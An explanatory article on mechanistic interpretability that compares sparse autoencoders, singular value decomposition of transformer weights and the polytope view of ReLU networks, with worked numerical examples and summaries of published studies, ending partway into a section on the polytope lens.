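# Polytopes and Singular Vectors as Alternatives to Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Neural Networks

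## Transformer weights, features and the singular value decomposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and use the result to predict or change the network's behaviour. Choosing the parts is difficult because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers without requiring them to fall into units that a person could understand one at a time. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the most popular way of finding such units is sparse dictionary learning. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a large set of directions in the activity of the network under study. Two alternatives are to divide the space of possible activity into polytopes, regions in which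 the network acts as a single simple function, and to apply the singular value decomposition, a standard operation of linear algebra, to the network's weights.

### Why single neurons disappoint

Sharkey and colleagues split reverse engineering into three steps: divide the network into components, guess what each component does, and test the guess. A bad division undermines both later steps. A division is good if a researcher can understand each component without knowing the state of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this property decomposability in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Twenty on-or-off components need only twenty explanations if their meanings are independent, but if their meanings all depend on one another, they could need a separate explanation for each of 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

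Neurons were the obvious candidates. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on, with an output that is linear in its inputs, or off, with an output of zero.

Some neurons have a single clear meaning, such as those in image classifiers that fire on curves, dog heads or cars. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on unrelated clusters such as "poetry" and "dice". It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the roughly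 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only 5,203 neurons (under 2%) got an explanation that captured more than half the variance in their activity. GPT-4 may have missed some patterns, but it would have to have missed a great many for individual neurons to be a good unit of interpretation.

Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the components that move information between words, are also polysemantic, and that whole layers are too coarse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still lists polysemanticity among the field's fundamental challenges.

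### Features and superposition

If neurons are the wrong units, the right ones would stand for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is about law". This working definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues considered three alternatives in their toy-model paper. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only human concepts, which would exclude anything a network discovers that people haven't. They settled on the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

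Their main hypothesis about features is that each corresponds to a direction, a unit vector in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and their directions are w₁, w₂, …, then the network's activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Detecting a feature may take a very nonlinear computation. The hypothesis concerns only the last step, from the features to the vector.

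On this picture, a neuron can be polysemantic for two reasons. The first is that the feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes, even though there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the axes would then separate the features. The second is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the space has dimensions. No rotation can separate them all, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is thus a hypothesis about representation that would explain the polysemanticity observed in neurons.

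Superposition is possible because features can use nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these that fit into n dimensions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network. Each artificial input x had five features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and reconstructed them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned constant vector. The loss weighted some features more heavily than others. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

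Features in the pentagon also interfere with one another. With unit vectors at equal angles, a feature present at strength 1 produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on the two far ones. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative constant in b can cancel a single reading of 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at full strength, its reading rises to 0.62 and looks like a real signal. At 90% sparsity both neighbours are present in only 1% of inputs, so this error adds little to the average loss. A version of the model without the ReLU did not use superposition at any sparsity; it kept the most important features, as principal component analysis would. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very unclear what generalises from such small models to real networks.

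### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d_model numbers. Most weight-based interpretability follows the account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which centres on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

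Because layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, rotating the whole space and every matrix to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. In theory, then, the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, and researchers have to find the interesting directions by other means. In practice, Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* confirms that some coordinates do stand out. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

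Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices for queries, keys, values and output. Writing xᵢ for the stream at the token being updated and xⱼ for the stream at a token it might draw on, a head computes

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

It divides the scores by a constant, blocks later tokens, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

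Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it passes along from there. A researcher can study the two separately. The four smaller matrices affect the head only through these products, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between W_O and W_V does not change the head's behavior.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes a = f(W_in x), where f is the activation function, and adds W_out a to the residual stream. Many language models use GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, as f. Each neuron corresponds to one row of W_in, the direction that activates it, and one column of W_out, the direction it adds to the stream when active. Because f sits between the two matrices, they can't be multiplied into a single matrix as the OV pair can, so methods that work on weights have to treat them separately.

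The models in the 2021 framework paper typically have 12 attention heads with d_head = 64, so d_model is 768. They have no MLP blocks, but MLPs are typically four times as wide as the residual stream, which would give 3,072 neurons at this width.

| Matrix | Shape (rows × columns) | At d_model = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (one head) | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 |
| W_O (one head) | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 |
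| QK matrix, OV matrix | d_model × d_model, rank at most d_head | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| W_in (MLP) | d_mlp × d_model | 3,072 × 768 |
| W_out (MLP) | d_model × d_mlp | 768 × 3,072 |

These sizes also suggest that the residual stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they can affect later layers only through the stream. Neurons aren't features, so the ratio doesn't show how many features the stream holds, but it makes superposition there easy to believe.

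Before each block takes input from the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned constant. All of this except the division is a fixed affine map (a linear map plus a constant vector), so a researcher can fold it into the next matrix. The division depends on the input but only rescales the vector. The learned multiplication changes the vector's direction, so an analysis that skips the folding step uses slightly wrong directions. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) leaves out layer normalisation altogether, on the ground that it changes magnitudes and not directions, which is strictly true only of the division.

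### Weights and activations

Every matrix in the table, including the QK matrix, consists of weights, which are set during training and do not change with the input. The network computes activations separately for each input. These include the residual stream, the MLP neurons' outputs and the attention pattern A, which describes where a head attends in a given text.

Most interpretability work runs a model on many inputs and analyses the activations. Dar and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that its conclusions may not hold for inputs outside the sample. They propose interpreting the parameters directly, without running the model. Their objection applies to sparse autoencoders, since the directions they learn depend on the dataset. However, a weight matrix may strongly amplify a direction that almost no real text excites, and nobody can tell this from the matrix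 alone.

### The singular value decomposition

A large matrix is hard to interpret entry by entry, and in the residual stream, where coordinates are more or less arbitrary, the entries mean little anyway. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix M as a sum of simpler ones:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and so are u₁, u₂, …. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. Applied to a vector x, the sum becomes

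Mx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

which gives each term a plain reading: measure how much of x lies along the input direction v, scale that amount by σ, and write the result along the output direction u. Textbooks call the u vectors left singular vectors and the v vectors right singular vectors.

If the matrix M has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then MᵀM has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The input directions of M are the eigenvectors of MᵀM (the vectors that MᵀM stretches without turning). These are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with stretching factors 45 and 5. The singular values of M are the square roots of these factors, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. Multiplying each input direction by M and rescaling to length one gives the output directions, (1, 3)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10.

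| Part | Reads | Scales by | Writes | Rows of the rank-one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | √45 | (1, 3)/√10 | (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) |
| 2 | (1, −1)/√2 | √5 | (3, −1)/√10 | (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

The two matrices in the last column add up to M. For the input (2, 0), the first part contributes (3, 9) and the second (3, −1), and their sum is (6, 8), the same output M gives. The squared singular values add up to 50, which is also the sum of the squared entries of M, so the first part alone accounts for 90% of the matrix by this measure. No other rank-one matrix comes closer to M. For larger matrices too, the sum of the first k parts is the best approximation of rank k.

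Every matrix has an SVD. Driscoll and Braun note in *Singular value decomposition* that the singular values are unique but the vectors are not. Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the choice of which end of a singular direction to call "positive" is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding pair of directions is equally valid, and if they are close, a small change in the matrix can rotate the vectors substantially. These ambiguities matter when assigning a meaning to each vector.

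Each part of an OV matrix reads one direction at the attended token and writes another at the current one. At the sizes above, a head has at most 64 such parts. Each part of a QK matrix contributes σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to the attention score, so both vectors read from the stream, one at each token, and neither writes to it. Dar and colleagues also split a head into rank-one pieces, which they call subheads, by pairing the columns and rows of the original query, key, value and output matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse in the middle of the product changes those pieces, but not the singular vectors or what the head does. However, the singular vectors have to be mutually perpendicular, which superposed features are not.

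### Three candidate units

The small matrix M can also show how the rival units of explanation differ. With a ReLU after each of its two outputs, an input (a, b) produces ReLU(3a) and ReLU(4a + 5b).

A sparse autoencoder would start from the inputs this layer receives in practice. If they were sparse mixtures of three properties, it could learn three overlapping directions in the two-dimensional plane, and the explanation would say which of the three are present. The polytope view starts from the ReLUs and uses regions of the plane as its units. The lines a = 0 and 4a + 5b = 0 cut the plane into four regions, and within each region the layer is one fixed linear map. That map is M where both neurons are on, M with the inactive neuron's row set to zero where one is off, and zero where both are off. A method based on weights uses components of M as its units, such as the two rank-one parts in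 the table, and these are the same whatever the inputs are. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally for looking at the weights, because dictionary learning describes what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights and the nonlinearities.

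## Sparse autoencoders: the case for learned directions

Methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) return at most one direction per dimension, so they can't find all the features in superposition. People who favour sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore look for an overcomplete dictionary, meaning a list of directions longer than the activation vector itself. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a very small language model, write an activation vector x as a sum of feature directions, as in the toy models of superposition, plus a constant vector b:

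x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions dᵢ have length one, and on any one input nearly all the amounts fᵢ should be zero.

Thousands of directions can be combined in endlessly many ways to give the same vector of a few hundred numbers. Sparsity makes it feasible to recover the amount of each direction, because far fewer combinations fit if only a handful of amounts can be nonzero. This problem is called compressed sensing, and its exact form is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Bricken and colleagues took this difficulty as a reason to prefer a weak method, since the network isn't solving NP-hard problems between its layers either and a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself can't access. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP block, so it should be about as good at reading features out of superposition. It also copes with very large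 datasets.

An alternative is to train networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this but gave up because neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose a network has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Their experiments with very sparse networks supported the same conclusion, so the remaining option was to decompose the activations after training.

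### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Researchers freeze the language model, run it on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors at one place in it, and train the SAE to reproduce them. The encoder computes the amounts and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b

The columns of W_d are the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, …. Each has an entry in f, and researchers often call these entries latents, to avoid assuming that every one of them is a feature of the network. In the L1 form, the training loss is

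L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller.

The TopK form has no such charge. It keeps the k largest encoder readings, sets the rest to zero, and minimises the reconstruction error alone:

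f = TopK(W_e(x − b)), L = ‖x − x̂‖².

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this version to a transformer trained on brain recordings. The researcher sets k, the number of features that can be active at once, so the limit is the same for a simple sentence and a complicated one.

For a small example, take a two-dimensional activation space and three dictionary entries: "law" at d₁ = (1, 0), "question" at d₂ = (0, 1) and "French" at d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Set the constant vectors to zero. A French legal text with 2 units of "law" and 1 of "French" has the activation

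x = 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

But x is also 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, which would make the text a legal question. Both descriptions use two entries and rebuild x exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. The L1 penalty does, because the amounts add up to 3 in the first description and 3.4 in the second. It favors the French legal text, which is right here. If the text had been a legal question with amounts 2.6 and 0.8, the penalty would have favored the wrong description, so the method relies on such cases being rare.

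The encoder has to find the amounts in a single step. Measuring x along each of the three directions gives 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, which are too high because the directions overlap. An encoder with rows (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (0, 1.25) gives 2, −2.67 and 1, and the ReLU turns the −2.67 into zero, which leaves the correct amounts of 2, 0 and 1. So the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same direction for both. This did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes hurt on MLP activations. When Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the Anthropic study, he let the two directions differ and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean identical directions).

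A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that keeps the encoder, decoder and sparsity but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each entry has one direction that switches it on and another that it writes, so a researcher can trace influence from layer to layer through fixed weights without passing through polysemantic neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, with a separate direction for each. One entry can thus replace near-copies in successive layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for transcoders over SAEs. However, a transcoder only learns to match the MLP's outputs on a dataset, and it may compute them differently from the MLP.

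### The founding results

The modern use of sparse autoencoders on language models began in December 2022 with *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at the AI company Conjecture. Lee Sharkey had just helped to propose the polytope view, and Beren Millidge the reading of singular vectors, so the three approaches came from overlapping groups of researchers.

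They first built artificial activations from known features. These were random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and compared its directions with the true ones. The SAE recovered the true features almost completely, as long as the penalty coefficient α lay within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. They had thought it might instead find directions that lowered the loss without matching the true features. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still worked. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a 2023 replication, confirmed the result.

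The second half of the report, on a small six-layer language model, was much less conclusive. With no known true features to compare against, the report relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed, which they often didn't. Sharkey later called these results underwhelming and blamed too little training. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, an estimate many readers had taken too seriously.

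A reader of the report pointed out that the L1 penalty biases feature activations downward. Suppose there is one feature, its true activation is 2, and the penalty coefficient α is 1. The loss is then (2 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1.5, so the SAE minimizes its loss by underestimating the activation. Sharkey agreed that L1 training should make activations systematically too small. TopK avoids this bias because it doesn't penalize the size of activations.

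Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, applied SAEs to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They scored interpretability automatically. One language model reads texts on which an entry is active and writes a description, and a model then uses that description to predict the entry's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. SAE entries scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and principal components, but the scores were modest. The first five entries from one layer got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage also shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be harder to describe from the input alone, because they are often better explained by their effect on the output.

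Their other test measured effects on the model's output. A model that reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name, copied the activations of selected SAE features from that run into the original run, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the new name. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to get the same change. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage over principal components, which suggests that sparsity explains the advantage. But a high penalty also makes the reconstruction worse, so the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the prediction as close to the target.

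Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons in far more detail. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 entries. One of its entries responds to DNA sequences. This entry's activity correlates at 0.8 with a simple statistical test for DNA strings, and switching it off makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. No single neuron responds to DNA in this way. DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of what activates the neuron with the most similar activity.

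To check whether such entries were typical, one author rated samples without knowing which came from neurons and which from the SAE. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it responded to. The median SAE entry scored 12, and he and his coauthors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Only one person rated the samples, which covered 162 neurons and entries, but the gap is large. In a further test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of an entry or neuron and had to distinguish the tokens it promotes from random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

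The dictionary left part of the layer unexplained. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 entries, it kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. The 512-entry dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, whereas the 4,096-entry dictionary had three. One of the three looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The finer division therefore reflected a real distinction, but the method has no rule for when to stop dividing, and separate training runs can produce different dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features exists, but they take no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features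 or features are just a convenient description.

### Interpretable entries in random networks

SAE entries could be easy to describe because the text is structured, regardless of what the network has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its entries fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training the transformer had created a richer structure.

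Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no word had a stable representation. They trained TopK SAEs (k = 32) with 64 times as many entries as dimensions, sampled 100 entries from each, and had a language model describe each entry and then judge from the description which tokens activate it.

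On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smaller models, the random networks scored lower, which fits Anthropic's finding. Heap and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the overlap. If an input is already a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z, the same sparse mixture along different directions. A random network can therefore pass on sparse structure from its input. In their toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to add sparse structure.

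However, the entries in random networks were simpler. In trained models, the entries' activity spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models the spread stayed low at every depth, so the entries responded to only one or a few specific tokens. The Anthropic study found the same after shuffling, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. An entry that fires only on "span" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but even an untrained network can have one.

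Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores can't prove that SAEs find something of value in trained networks. This weakens Cunningham and colleagues' first experiment more than their second. The first relies on description scores, which can't separate what a network has learned from what was in its input. The second relies on the network's ability to complete the sentence about Alice and Bob, which a random network hasn't learned to do. Bricken and colleagues make a related point about their own evidence. An SAE is trained without information about what later layers do with an activation, so if an entry has sensible effects on the output, those effects must come from the model.

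### Detecting harmful requests

A more practical doubt is whether SAEs help with anything that simpler methods can't do. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples and classifies by the projection onto it. A linear probe should do well on data like its training set, but the team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful SAE entries is less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

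They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of them wrapped in jailbreaks (texts designed to get round a model's refusals). For the hard test they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. These included jailbreaks the probes had not seen and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capitals. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

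The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the hard test. Probes using a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, they fitted it and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. A linear probe scored 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

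The team thought the SAEs might have failed to learn the right entries, or that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. They also became less sure that their original prediction was sound. But they had wanted an SAE to be competitive on some task that people outside interpretability care about, and other groups were reporting similar failures, so they lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in it, and they included transcoders in this judgement.

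*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets. The probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising but lost their advantage when they put more effort into building a good baseline. That is a reason to discount positive results that rest on weak baselines, though it doesn't rule out every positive result. Smith and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes had a slight edge.

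### Searching for unknown features

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find features that nobody thought to test for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends using SAEs to find such features.

The DeepMind project contains an example. Among the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only their harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data before running the final comparison, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. They doubt they would have noticed the error with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. But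 *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar discoveries with simpler tools, such as checking which ordinary texts most strongly activate a linear probe. So SAEs are useful for this kind of search, but it is unclear how much they add to simpler tools.

SAEs have also succeeded on single tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier work in which SAE features helped to remove bias from a classifier, exposed misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and suppressed a particular kind of code with little labelled data. It notes that each study examines one example closely and that the comparisons vary in rigour. Some of the faults may be fixable. Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the loss, as a promising improvement. Sharkey raises the more fundamental objection that directions that are easy to separate in the activations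 may not be the ones the network computes with.

Researchers still use SAEs to explore models despite these objections. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) introduces them as a scalable way to break activations into interpretable parts and builds on them without revisiting the debate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions their foundations, again comparing them with random baselines. As of 2026, the larger claim by SAE proponents, that the learned directions are the network's own units, remains unproven.

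## Polytopes: the case for regions of activation space

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each direction in its dictionary one meaning, which should hold however much of that direction an activation contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, calls the underlying idea the linear representation hypothesis and distinguishes two versions of it. The weak version is that a direction can represent a concept effectively, and the strong version is that directions are the best representation of every concept. The review cites linear probes, SAEs and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change what a model does) as evidence for the weak version. The polytope view conflicts with the strong version because the layers that read an activation are nonlinear, so a direction's effect on them can depend on how much of it is present.

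### How ReLU neurons divide a space

A ReLU neuron with weights w and constant b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The weights set its orientation, and the constant shifts it away from the origin. The neuron's output is an affine function of x on each side, so a whole layer is affine within any region where no neuron switches.

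Several neurons together cut the space into polytopes, each with its own affine map. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

The lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cut the plane into four polytopes. Each polytope has a spline code, which marks every neuron, in order, as on (1) or off (0).

| Spline code | Where it applies | Output y |
|---|---|---|
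| 00 | x₁ < 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 0 |
| 10 | x₁ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ |
| 01 | x₁ < 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 11 | x₁ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |

(In the toy models of superposition, "polytope" means something else: the shape, such as the pentagon, whose corners are the feature directions.)

The input (0.4, 0.4) lies in the polytope with code 10, so the output is 0.4. Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.8) changes the code to 11. There h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.6, so the output is −0.4, whereas a linear network's output would have doubled. If a positive output meant "cat" and a negative one "dog", the classification would change even though the direction of the input stayed the same. The constant −1 causes this. Without it, both lines would pass through the origin, so scaling an input up would never move it across a line, and doubling the input would always double the output.

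A second layer subdivides each polytope of the first. Within one polytope, the second layer's inputs are affine functions of x, so each of its neurons has a flat boundary there. These functions differ in the next polytope, so the boundary continues at another angle, forming a bent hyperplane across the whole space. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that the polytopes remain convex in networks of any depth, meaning that a straight line between two points in a polytope never leaves it. They also note that several polytopes can share one affine map. For instance, if a whole later layer is off, switching an earlier neuron on or off does not change the output.

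### Counting the regions

In a space with d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k hyperplanes out of n. Hyperplanes with random positions reach this maximum. If n is no larger than d, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every possible code has a region. Two lines in a plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the small network. Three lines give only 7, so one of the eight possible codes never occurs. When n is much larger than d, the sum is roughly nᵈ/d!.

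The number of regions quickly becomes unmanageable. For a single layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons whose input is a 768-dimensional residual stream, the formula gives a number about 750 digits long.

Depth could make things even worse, because the largest number of regions a network can have grows exponentially with its depth. But Hanin and Rolnick proved that for a network of N neurons with random weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d! when N is at least d. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how tightly their constants bunch together, and the bound is the same for shallow and deep networks. They explain that a neuron creates many regions only if its input crosses the threshold many times as x moves, which requires very steep or very finely coordinated responses. Random weights are unlikely to produce either, and gradient-based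 training seems to have trouble learning them.

The theorem's assumptions could fail during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began near N²/2, as the formula suggests, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. To raise the count, they then made a network with three layers of 32 neurons, for which N²/2 is 4,608, memorise random labels for random points in a plane. Memorisation raised the number only by a small factor. In an earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they had found that the number of regions along a line is on average proportional to the number of neurons, compared with a worst case of 2ᴺ. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that shallow networks had slightly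 more regions than deep ones in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments.

This result is of limited help for interpretability because the exponent in the bound is the dimension of the space. A slice may contain a few thousand regions, but the full activation space of a language model contains far too many to list, so anyone explaining a model with polytopes has to explain groups of them. The experiments also used small, plain networks, and Hanin and Rolnick had not checked the technical details for residual networks, which include transformers.

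### Networks as splines

A spline is a function made of simple pieces, each valid in its own region. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, showed that a large class of deep networks consists of layers of max-affine splines, which have the form

z(x) = the largest of a₁·x + b₁, a₂·x + b₂, …

Taking the largest value selects the right piece, so there is no need to work out which region x is in first. A ReLU neuron is the simplest case, with the two pieces 0 and w·x + b.

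The network's output on an input x is therefore Ax + c, where the matrix A and the vector c depend only on the region that contains x. In a classifier, A has one row per class. Balestriero and Baraniuk read each row as a template for its class, which the network compares with the input by an inner product. The templates change from region to region. In the small network above, the template is (1, 0) in region 10 and (−1, −2) in region 11. In a longer version of the work, *Mad Max* (2018), they also use the regions to measure the distance between two images. Images in the same region count as similar, and the distance between other images depends on how their codes differ. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to massive activations, the few extremely large values that appear inside language models.

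### From directions to groups of polytopes

Black, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture brought this theory into mechanistic interpretability in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). The paper begins with two problems for directions, both caused by nonlinearity.

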